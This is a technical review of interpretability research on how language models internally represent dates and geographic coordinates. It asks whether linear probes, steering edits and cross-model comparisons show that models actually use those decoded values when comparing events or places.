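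The assumed spreads are reasonable. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 historical figures per decade, so their 37,539 figures must cover at least 107 decades. Even if those decades were consecutive, the figures would have a spread of about 310 years, and the actual figures go back to 1000 BC. A spread of 310 years would raise the score for figures a century apart to 71%, and a spread of 500 years would lower it to 64%. Release dates spaced evenly from 1950 to 2020 would have a spread of 20 years, giving a score of 70% for releases five years apart.

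The same arithmetic applies to the Reno question. If the longitudes of American places have a spread of 14° and the R² of 0.864 for US places holds for longitude, the typical error is 5.2°. Reno is 2.65° west of San Diego, and a calculator using the decoded longitudes would order two places that far apart correctly 64% of the time. Llama-2-70b got the order wrong in all ten attempts, but these tested only one pair, and the calculator would also get about one such pair in three wrong.

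The formula ignores that a least-squares fit pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean, which narrows the decoded gaps. For normally distributed values, this multiplies the number inside Φ by √R², so the 67% becomes 65%. The formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed, which may be wrong. For Llama-2-7b, with an R² of 0.785 and the same assumed spread of 400 years, the typical error is 185 years, and under a normal distribution half the errors should be below 125 years. Barenholtz measured a median of 95 years. Either the spread is smaller than 400 years or, more likely, the probe makes many modest errors and a few very large ones, in which case it orders close pairs somewhat better than the table indicates.

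A larger correction could come from errors that nearby items share. If a probe dates all medieval Italians 80 years too late, the mistake cancels when one compares Dante with Marco Polo. With a correlation ρ between the two errors, the formula becomes

P(correct order) = Φ(Δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

If the errors in two decoded dates have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the score for historical figures a century apart rises from 67% to 73%, and at ρ = 0.9 it reaches 92%. Real ordering could therefore be much better than the table shows, but there is little evidence of this for dates. Death years within a single century have a standard deviation of about 29 years. If the errors were independent and of the size estimated for Llama-2-7b, the correlation between decoded and true years within a century would be roughly 0.14, close to the 0.12 that Barenholtz found.

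### What rough values cannot explain

Coarseness can account for many wrong answers on close pairs, but it cannot account for Llama 3.1's results. The model named the exact year of more than half the events that Wallat and colleagues gave it, yet ordered events a century apart no better than chance. The events date from 1750 to 2023. If they are spaced evenly, their standard deviation is 79 years, and even a poor readout with an R² of 0.3 would order about 72% of pairs a century apart correctly. A readout would score 50% only if it had practically no information about the date, and a model that can name the year has that information. A habit of answering "True" would also produce a score of 50%, but the problem would then be how the model uses the dates, not the dates themselves.

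GPT-4's scores looked more favourable to the coarseness explanation because they rose steadily with separation. The formula shows that they rose too slowly. One can turn it round and ask what error would produce each score:

| Separation | GPT-4, correct order | Error that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56.9% | 4 years |
| 5 years | 64.0% | 10 years |
| 10 years | 70.1% | 13 years |
| 30 years | 79.4% | 26 years |
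| 100 years | 86.6% | 64 years |

If GPT-4's dates were all equally imprecise, the error would be the same in every row. An error of 13 years fits the pairs a decade apart, but it would produce almost no mistakes on pairs a century apart, and GPT-4 got more than one in eight of those wrong. GPT-4 probably had most dates exactly right and a few badly wrong, and on some questions it failed however far apart the events were. Wallat and colleagues also counted refusals as errors, which could account for some of those failures.

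A cleaner test is to ask the model for the values first and then use only the ones it gets right. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. They asked it for birth years, death years and latitudes, and with the best wording it got 67 to 72% right (a latitude counted as right if the whole number of degrees matched). They then built 5,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", from the entities it had answered correctly. Comparing the model's own answers would give the right result for practically all the questions about years.

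| Quantity | Recall, best wording | Comparison, best wording | Comparison, worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 72.3% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Death year | 67.0% | 74.8% | 50.1% |
| Latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% | 37.8% |

So about a quarter of the year comparisons failed even with both years known and the most favourable of ten wordings. The latitude result is less secure because the paper's sample question has the wrong answer. It asks whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's and gives "Yes" as the expected response, but Cairo, at 30.04° N, is further south. If the answer key contains more such errors, the 56.0% figure is too low.

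This experiment also comes close to supplying a matched baseline for people and places. El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted a linear readout to hidden states from the comparison questions themselves. They used partial least squares, a regression that first reduces the hidden states to a few directions, in this case five. R² exceeded 0.8 for all three quantities. They did not go on to compute answers from the decoded values, but one can estimate how that would have gone. For two items picked at random, with normally distributed values, the chance that the decoded order is right is

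½ + arcsin(√R²)/π

which is 85% for an R² of 0.8. That is about ten points above the model's own score on years and nearly thirty above its score on latitude. The estimate is probably generous. The readout came only from comparisons that the model had answered correctly, and a few people from antiquity can raise the R² for birth years without helping to order the modern majority. Still, it suggests that even the rough values in Llama-3-8B's hidden states would support better answers than the model gave.

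### Decoded values against stated answers

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, computed answers from decoded values for numbers written in digits. They first asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580. The seven open models they probed, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered 50 to 70% correctly. They then fitted linear probes to decode the logarithm of each number and compared the two decoded values. This worked when one number was much larger, but it became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two and fell to chance when they differed by less than about 15%.

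So the probe-and-compute baseline was no use on close pairs. Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to pick the larger number directly from the hidden state at the end of the question. It was right 93.5 to 98.9% of the time, and for four of the seven models it did much better on close pairs than comparing the decoded sizes. Those four models had presumably compared the numbers internally, using more precise values than the size probe recovered, and then failed to turn the result into an answer. A low baseline score is therefore weak evidence that a model's own values are imprecise.

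Some of this gap comes from unfamiliarity with the task. The classifier was trained on these questions, while the models saw only one worked example. Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever it was. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on questions of this kind) raised the models' average from 57.3% to 91.6%. The models also don't have general trouble comparing numbers, since they made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

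A similar comparison for single values suggests when decoded values should be more accurate than the model's stated answers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, had Llama 3 8B complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" for 3,142 US counties. They compared its answers with the predictions of a linear probe on the same prompts, testing the probe only on US states left out of its training data. For common statistics such as population, the model's answers were at least as good as the decoded values, and for many large counties they were exact. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe ranked counties much more accurately. The model's answers clustered on a few values, while the probe's predictions varied smoothly but were never exact. If places and dates follow the same pattern,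 the probe-and-compute baseline should do best on obscure towns and minor figures, while computing from the model's stated values should work better for famous ones such as Rome or Dante.

*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) matched the two measurements even more closely. It asked video models to count the repetitions in clips of an exercise repeated between 1 and 20 times. For the strongest models, it also fitted a linear probe to the hidden state from which the model produces its answer, and the probe recovered the count substantially more accurately than the model reported it. On clips with 14 or more repetitions, no general-purpose model came within one of the correct count more than 22.2% of the time, and the answers clustered on a few numbers. The task requires no second value or formula, so the loss occurred between the last hidden state and the stated answer. The same could happen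 with a latitude or a year.

### Longitude and the globe

So far the calculation has assumed that a model's values lie on a straight scale, with errors of the same size everywhere. This assumption fails for longitude at the date line. Two points on the equator at 179° E and 179° W are 222 km apart, and the haversine formula gives that distance if it receives the right coordinates. But neighbouring places tend to have similar hidden states, and a linear probe on longitude would have to output +179 for one point and −179 for the other. When the probe cannot separate the two sides, a least-squares fit predicts a value near their average of 0°, the longitude of Greenwich.

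Three coordinates remove the break. With φ for latitude and λ for longitude, a place on a globe of radius 1 lies at

x = cos φ · cos λ, y = cos φ · sin λ, z = sin φ

and the two points at the date line now have almost identical coordinates. On the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted linear probes to x, y and z, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. The experiment left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country. It took the hidden state at the last token of each bare name, 70% of the way up the layers, and kept a fifth of the places for testing. The average error was 535 miles (861 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth.

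The decoded points form a recognisable globe, but this doesn't show that a globe fits the model's representations better than a flat map. The post gives no error for a flat map on the same places, and the filter kept only places whose country the model identified correctly, which makes rough placement easier. A commenter also suspected that simple statistics of which place names occur together would give a similar result.

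If the errors in this globe are independent and equally large in all directions, an average error of 861 km means about 540 km along each axis for one place, and about 760 km along each axis for the difference between two places. That is a tolerable 12% of the straight-line distance from New York to Rome. For two cities 500 km apart, however, the errors would mostly push the decoded points further apart, and the computed distance would typically be around 1,400 km. Short distances would therefore be badly overestimated, though less so if the two cities shared some of their error.

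Two studies give further evidence that models can represent round shapes. Feuerstein and colleagues fit the longitudes of populated places better when they treated longitude as a loop, with a correlation of 0.931. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, decoded the positions of objects in the night sky from open models with around 100 billion parameters. In the better cases, the readout accounted for 65 to 85% of the variance, with median errors of 12° to 21°. They also checked that the sphere was not a by-product of a flat sky map. On the Earth's surface, 12° is about 1,300 km, so this sphere is less accurate than the globe.

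The straight-scale assumption may also make the decoded values look coarser than they are. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) trained a probe on Llama-2-7b to learn which smooth functions of a release date or location to predict, instead of fixing the date or coordinates as the target. The hidden states encoded several such functions, some more precisely than the date or coordinates. Suitable combinations of the time functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and suitable combinations of the place functions picked out many American states. The 6-year error for entertainment is therefore the error of one straight-scale readout, not a limit on what the hidden states contain.

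### Compressed time

A scale can also be stretched in some parts and squeezed in others. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had 12 models rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. They converted each rating to a distance by subtracting it from 1 and compared it with three formulas. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two years. Another was the number of digits one would have to change to turn one year into the other. The third measured each year from a reference year R, which they set at 2025:

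d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

for two years on the same side of R. For years on opposite sides, the logarithms are added instead. Under this formula the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log(20/10), or 0.69 in natural logarithms, and the distance between 1605 and 1615 is log(420/410), or 0.024. The recent decade counts for about 29 times as much as the old one.

This third formula fitted the ratings best in most of the models, and the pattern was clearer in larger ones. When the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the plain logarithm fitted most models best. Li and colleagues also estimated each model's reference year separately, by finding where neighbouring years seemed least alike. They got 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. When they trained linear probes on the Qwen models' hidden states during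 the task, the plain logarithmic distance was easiest to decode in the early layers and the distance measured from 2025 was easiest in the later ones. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings in four models similarly peaked at the present, falling gradually towards the recent past and more steeply towards the near future.

These ratings are not errors, because nobody told the models what "similar" meant, and a historian might well agree that 1605 and 1615 have more in common than 2005 and 2015. The prompts also contained the years as digits, so the study does not show how a model places a person whose death year it has to recall. If a model did use such a scale for recalled dates, it would confuse old dates more easily than recent ones and underestimate intervals in the distant past, but it would still keep dates before the reference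 year in the right order. Compression also would not make the blurred timeline explain GPT-4's scores. Measured from 2025, the century from 1750 to 1850 is about 12 times as long as the decade from 1750 to 1760, against 10 times on an ordinary calendar, so an error small enough to match the score at a decade would still produce almost no mistakes at a century.

A model can have compressed scales and make poor comparisons without one causing the other. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between hidden states for 19 durations, from one second to a year, and 14 lengths, from one metre to 1,000 km. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a logarithmic scale fitted better than a linear one at every layer in the upper half of the network, but both models performed at chance when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater.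 Compression alone cannot explain the chance performance, because a logarithmic scale keeps values in order. The questions also stated both quantities, so the models had nothing to recall.

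## Does changing the decoded value change the model's answer?

By the estimate above, values decoded from Llama-3-8B would order people's birth years correctly about ten percentage points more often than the model does. Either the model handles these values badly or it does not use them. An intervention can help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose researchers change the hidden state so that the year the probe decodes for Marco Polo's death changes from 1324 to 1300. If the model relies on that value to answer "Did Dante die before Marco Polo?", its answer should switch from "yes" to "no", because Dante died in 1321.

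### What an intervention has to rule out

A linear probe reads a year as a weighted sum, h · w. To move the reading by Δ years, one adds a multiple of the weights to the hidden state:

h′ = h + (Δ / ‖w‖²) · w

This works because h′ · w = h · w + Δ, and no smaller change to h shifts the reading by Δ. In practice most researchers add a direction v at some strength α, without working out how many years or degrees α stands for.

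Any large change to a hidden state can disrupt a network, so a changed answer isn't enough to show that the model uses the decoded year. The usual control is to add a vector of the same length in a random direction. This control is necessary but weak, because in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along the probe's direction, or along any other direction the model might use. If the random vector has no effect, the size of the change alone doesn't explain the new answer, but something other than the year still could.

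*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a case where comparison with a random push was not enough. In a Qwen model, a push designed for one task had an effect of 0.544 on that task, compared with 0.175 for a random push of equal length and 0.665 for a push designed for a different task. In a Llama model, only the push designed for the task worked. A fair test for birth years would therefore also try other meaningful directions, such as the one for population.

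The answer should also change in the right direction and by a sensible amount. Moving Marco Polo's decoded death date a decade earlier should reverse the model's answer about whether he or Dante died first, but moving it one year earlier, or later by any amount, should not.

Finally, the edit should leave unrelated answers intact. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested for this alongside a random control. On Llama 3.1 8B, its edits scored 0.56 for producing the intended change, but they made 21% of correct answers about other concepts wrong.

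### Edits to a value the model states

The best evidence comes from recall questions. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They used partial least squares, which El-Shangiti and colleagues later adopted, to find the directions in the hidden states that best predicted the model's answers. They then shifted the hidden states along one direction at a time, in five neighbouring layers about 30% of the way up the network and at up to four tokens around the end of the name.

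The table shows the birth year the model gave for Popper, who was born in 1902, after pushes along three of the directions. A strength of 1 or −1 is the largest push tried either way.

| Strength of push | Direction 1 | Direction 5 | Direction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 (no push) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 | 1902 |
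| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Rank correlation over all strengths | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Direction 5 gives nearly the right order throughout, but the steps are very uneven. A full push forward adds 110 years, while a full push back removes only 22. The directions therefore work more as a way to move the answer later or earlier than as a way to set a specific year. The model's population answers were even less proportionate to the push. It normally put the population of the German town of Zittau at 40,000, and stronger pushes raised this to 7.5 billion.

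Across 100 people or places not used to find the directions, the average rank correlation between the push and the stated value was 0.84 for birth year and 0.55 for longitude. The correlation may be lower for longitude partly because longitude wraps around at 180°.

Pushing along the birth-year direction also changed the years of death the model stated, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But the edits also affected unrelated properties. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation between the edits and the model's answers was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for unrelated ones. The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use the same directions for "large" and "small" whatever the quantity.

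Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights resembled their probes. One neuron in Llama-2-7b correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activation at a series of values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", so that the next token gave the decade. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for the one song, one film and one book they show. They ran the same test on nine other neurons from the same layer. This is direct evidence that the model uses the neuron when it states a date, though three works are a small sample.

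They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten of the worst-affected passages were about climate. In the worst case, the model had to complete a town's climate classification, and the loss rose by 2.107, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about eight. For one of the time neurons, most of the passages introduced the title of a pop single or album from the early 1990s.

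These are the most extreme cases from a large body of text, and no random neurons were ablated for comparison. Still, they suggest that the model uses a rough position to help predict the climate and a rough date to help predict which album came out that year, neither of which requires comparing two places or two dates.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited city positions in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted a city's hidden state in small steps so that the coordinates decoded by the probe moved closer to the city's true coordinates or further away. To measure the effect, they used a separate classifier, trained beforehand to name the country from the model's final layer. The classifier became more accurate when the decoded coordinates moved closer and less accurate when they moved away. Adding random noise did not change its accuracy.

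They then had GPT-Neo complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". The results were very lopsided:

| Edit (80 steps) | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy | Change in score of the correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.2 points | +0.4 points | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true position | −49.6 points | −69.8 points | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates helped little because the model was already doing about as well as it could. They may be right, but the collapse is weak evidence that the model uses coordinates. Editing towards the true position stops once the decoded position is correct, whereas editing away from it has no natural stopping point, and with a squared-error loss each step is larger than the last. After 80 steps the hidden state may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and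 the random-noise control covered only the classifier. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that training rewarded these models for predicting likely text, so the natural measure is how probable an answer is, not whether it is true.

A more informative edit moved Tokyo's reading to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer from Japan. This is the predicted direction, but a model with no coordinates could behave in the same way. In the toy model described earlier, which has only a membership vector v_c for each country, a push of size t along the latitude probe w changes the support for country c in proportion to its average latitude φ̄_c:

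v_c · (t·w) = t · φ̄_c

Pushing south therefore makes every southern country a more likely answer and every northern one less likely, even though the model doesn't represent latitude. Edits to countries can't settle whether the probe supplied the geometry, so it would be better to test edits to two towns in the same country.

### Edits to a value the model has to compare

Heinzerling and Inui ended by asking whether these directions also matter for a question such as "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" They then worked with El-Shangiti and colleagues on the experiment that comes closest to answering this. The experiment, whose recall, comparison and decoding results are given above, also tested the effect of edits on the same model, Llama-3-8B.

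The researchers gave the model a comparison question, left the first name alone, and pushed the hidden state at the last token of the second name along the first of the readout's five components. They repeated this at each layer and compared it with a push in a random direction. Their measure was the share of answers that changed:

EI = (1/N) · Σ 1[answer before the push ≠ answer after it]

For birth and death years, the push changed far more answers than a random push did. For latitude the difference was much smaller, and El-Shangiti and colleagues accept that the model may not use this direction. The birth-year effect also appeared in two other models of similar size. It peaked at about layer 11 of 32 in Mistral-7B and at about layers 3 and 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

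In all three models the effect disappeared about halfway up the network. The upper layers may still use the year, because attention carries information from the name to later tokens, and after that it is too late to change the answer by changing the hidden state at the name. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the same pattern for questions about weekdays and months, where the model copied the starting day or month to the final token at layers 15 to 17.

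El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models first extract both values and then use these directions to compare them. The experiment supports a more modest claim, because their measure counts any change of answer, including the opposite of the change the push should cause. For example, if a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions like "Was A born before B?" and "no" to the rest, pushing B far into the future should turn every "no" into "yes". But a push that damages the model so that it always answers "no" would also change half the answers, so the measure would be 50% in both cases. The random control makes general damage a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out damage specific to this direction. Counting changes from "no" to "yes" separately from changes from "yes" to "no" would distinguish the two cases.

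The choice of control also matters, because Heinzerling and Inui found that in Llama 2 7B, shifts along the direction for one property changed answers about other properties almost as much as answers about that property. A shift along the birth-year direction might therefore change a general representation of "more" or "less". El-Shangiti and colleagues did not test directions for other properties or examine how the results depend on the size of the shift.

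The weak result for latitude is hard to interpret because the model got only 56% of those comparisons right. If it compares latitudes on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.56, so k is 12%. Even a perfect edit could then change only that 12% of answers for the right reason. On the other 88%, a random push could easily turn one guess into another, which would narrow the difference between the two kinds of push. For birth years, the model got 75.6% right, so k is 51%. The model may well use latitude whenever it makes a real comparison, but the experiment could hardly have detected it.

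The push also followed only one component, while the readout used five, so some of the original value may have remained. This matters if latitude depends more on the other components. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that pushes work less reliably when the examples used to build them disagree about the direction or overlap along it. A failed push may therefore mean only that a single straight direction describes the quantity poorly.

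Fitting the readout only to correct comparisons makes sense for studying how a comparison succeeds, but the gap concerns the questions the model gets wrong. Editing the decoded values could help explain those errors. If the model wrongly orders two people born five years apart, one could move their decoded birth years 50 years apart. If the answer became correct, the original values were probably too close together for the model to distinguish. If it stayed wrong, the fault would more likely lie in how the model compares the values.

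A model may also reach its answer without comparing the values. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They tested how well models' choices could be predicted from how often each name had appeared in the training text, which name came first in the question, and the true values. In small models trained from scratch, frequency was the best predictor at first, then position, and finally the true values. In models that saw few or no worked comparisons in training, the true values never became the best predictor. The same order appeared in the OLMo-2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every model and task showed every phase.

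One of the nine tasks was about the birth years of well-known people. If a model tends to name the more famous person, and the birth-year direction partly tracks fame, then shifting activations along that direction could change answers without the model comparing any years. Fame could also hide a real effect, since a model that chooses by fame will give the same answer however far the decoded year is shifted.

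### The same time in more than one form

An edit that changes the year a model states does not necessarily change how the model uses that year elsewhere. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines two indications of which year a model treats as the present. One is the year it states, and the other is the tense it uses after a phrase such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is past.

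Between layers 4 and 22 of OLMo2-7B, researchers found a single direction that carried the information relevant to tense. Replacing the hidden state's value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year changed the tense as predicted. Replacing the value along a randomly chosen direction did not. The researchers found no consistent mechanism for the stated year.

They then tried to change which year the model treated as current. Naming a different year in the prompt changed the stated year as intended for 94.6% of 351 target years, but changed the year implied by tense as intended for only 1.7%. Edits to the weights could move the tense-based year to within six years of the target, but then the stated year hardly changed. So models can hold the same quantity in two forms that respond to different edits. If this is also true of birth years, Heinzerling and Inui's success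 in changing stated years does not guarantee that the same edit would affect a comparison.

Facts that change over time point to a similar problem. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) replaced the hidden state at a subject's name with the state from a prompt about a different year. In all four models, this moved the answer towards the one correct for that year. Applying the same shift for the year to every subject produced at most about a quarter of this effect. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the subject, and a single direction for time would miss it.

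### Order and calendar arithmetic

Several recent experiments have changed models' answers about the order of events, but the input supplied the times. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B short passages in which three people each did something on a stated date, and asked who was first. Adding random noise to as few as two dimensions that encoded the date lowered the model's accuracy, while adding it to randomly chosen dimensions had no detectable effect unless it covered about 100 of them.

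This control is better than usual because it shows how concentrated the information is. But the researchers added the noise at the first layer, where it may simply have made the word "January" hard to recognise. Noise in later layers had less effect. The researchers also lowered accuracy without trying to change the answer to a particular person.

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one time-related direction from a single attention component reduced performance at recalling the order of passages in a long text by 10 to 15%, to near chance.

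*On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) moved the encoded time of a sound towards the beginning or the end of a recording, and the models' answers to before-or-after questions shifted towards the matching relation. El-Shangiti and colleagues' measure could not show this kind of result. But the audio models had just heard the recording and did not have to recall when anything happened.

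Calendar questions allow tighter tests because they have few possible answers and each edit should produce a specific one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that, for prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", the hidden states represent the seven weekdays in order around a circle. Moving the starting day to another point on the circle changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did, as long as the edit came early in the network. GPT-2 had similar circles for weekdays and months but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

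A model that answers well may not calculate with the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" When they replaced the encoded starting month with that of another question just before a key step in layer 18, the answer changed to the month expected from the swap more than 95% of the time. When they made the swap immediately after that step, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, so this step is where the model uses the starting month.

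The model used ordinary addition for this step. It treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and only later converted 14 to February. Inserting the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". The circle was present at the month's own token, but it didn't appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A probe can therefore find a real structure that has little to do with how the model calculates.

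The same method located some of the errors. The model often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues transferred its internal result into a plain addition problem, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of such cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. As with the numbers that Yuchi and colleagues studied, the error came after the main calculation.

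The path along which hidden states are moved also affects the model's answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the same model's hidden states from one answer to another, for example from Monday to Thursday. When they followed the curve on which the weekdays lie, the answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Ages behaved similarly, although they do not form a loop. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with how much the model's answers differed, compared with only 0.36 for straight-line distances.

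The uneven steps in Heinzerling and Inui's results may have the same cause. If the hidden states for years or latitudes lie on a curve, a long push along a straight line moves the hidden state away from those that represent real years or latitudes. A weak or erratic response would then be due to the edit.

### Distance and direction between named places

No published experiment appears to have tested whether changing a named city's decoded coordinates changes a model's answers about that city's distance or direction from another. The closest published work edits something other than those coordinates.

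*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) swapped hidden states between prompts that place something a stated number of miles from a named location and prompts that say only "near", using 249 place names. The swaps changed the model's output, but had less effect for "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles". These preliminary results concern how a model processes a distance stated in the prompt, and the experiment did not edit the places' encoded positions.

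*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested directions for spatial relations, such as "above" and "left of", between objects in described scenes. It pushed hidden states along these directions and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the push 74.3% of the time overall, and in all 100 cases each for "above" and "below". However, the push was at the final token, just before the model answers, so it may have made the word "above" more likely without changing any internal representation of where the object is.

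Tiblias and colleagues also gave models a task about cities and found that a sphere fitted the hidden states better than the flat and cylindrical alternatives, but they did not edit those states.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt. It takes a network trained only on random routes through Manhattan, shifts the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its goal, and checks whether the network's next move reaches the goal from there. The size of the edit is known, and only one next move is correct.

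The same could be done with New York and Rome. Moving Rome's decoded longitude 10° east should raise the distance from 6,891 km to about 7,580 km and change the initial bearing from 57.3° to about 52.8°. It should not change whether Rome is further north than New York, so that question can be used to check for side effects. For the reasons above, the edit would have to follow any curve in the representation and be made before the model has copied the position to later tokens.

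Until someone runs such a test, the evidence is much stronger for recall than for questions about how two values relate. Editing the decoded year can make a model state an earlier or later year, and the stated years roughly follow the order of the edited values, though the edits often have side effects. Such edits also change answers about which of two people was born or died first, so the models probably use something related to the year in those comparisons. It is unclear whether the answers change in the right direction. For latitude, the only relevant experiment used a model that could barely do the task.

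## Do models with more decodable values reason better?

Larger models usually have more decodable coordinates and dates, and they also answer more questions correctly. This is weak evidence of a connection, because larger models are better at almost everything. A more careful comparison could help choose between the three explanations of the gap, since only the coarse-values explanation predicts a strong link between decodability and correct answers.

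### Dates in five languages

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares decodability with accuracy across models. The researchers started with 750 English questions, split equally among date arithmetic, time zones and how an event relates to a date. In one question, models had to work out when a tower was ready if construction started on 27 December 2000 and took exactly 14 years. The researchers translated the questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, had native speakers check the translations, and wrote every date in four formats, some of which used the Islamic or the Chinese lunar calendar. The resulting benchmark, MultiTempBench, has 15,000 questions. Models had to answer directly, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Its grades matched those of the majority of human graders on 87% of a sample of 250 answers.

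To measure decodability, the researchers collected hidden states for dates in each year from 1990 to 2024 and fitted a linear probe to predict the year from them. They did the same for months and days and combined the results into one R² for each model and language. The table shows how strongly this R² correlated with accuracy across models. The last column gives the correlation between accuracy on time-zone questions and how much a model's tokenizer breaks up dates.

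| Language | Text in a large web collection | Accuracy and decodability | Accuracy and broken-up dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | 0.77 | −0.15 |
| German | 66 GB | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | 0.75 | −0.13 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | 0.34 | −0.54 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | 0.10 | −0.74 |

In English and Chinese, models whose hidden states put the dates closer to a straight line also answered better. The year usually mattered more than the month or the day. There was almost no connection in Hausa, but ten of the 14 models with published scores got fewer than 20% of the Hausa questions right. Most of them probably could not understand the questions, in which case a good representation of years would not have helped.

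The researchers then fitted a regression to 285,000 answers, from 19 models on all 15,000 questions:

correct ~ fragmentation × decodability × language group + question + model

The multiplication signs mean that the regression includes each factor and every combination of them. The last two terms account for differences in difficulty between questions and in baseline between models. In English, German and Chinese, the coefficient for a one-standard-deviation increase in decodability was 0.087, or about nine percentage points if read as a change in the probability of a correct answer. The coefficient for fragmentation was 0.009. In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.126.

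This is better evidence than the raw correlations because the separate baselines account for some, but not all, of the advantage of generally strong models. The remaining variation also includes differences between languages within a single model. A model that learned more from English than from German text would probably have both more decodable dates and better answers in English.

The number of answers also makes the result look more precise than it is. If each model has one decodability score per language, the three languages with the most text have only 57 scores between them. With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.91 for the English correlation of 0.77, and from about 0 to 0.75 for the German correlation of 0.44. These results can't establish that the two correlations differ. The division into language groups is also rough, since Arabic, with 28 GB of text,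 is much closer to Chinese than to Hausa in the amount of text.

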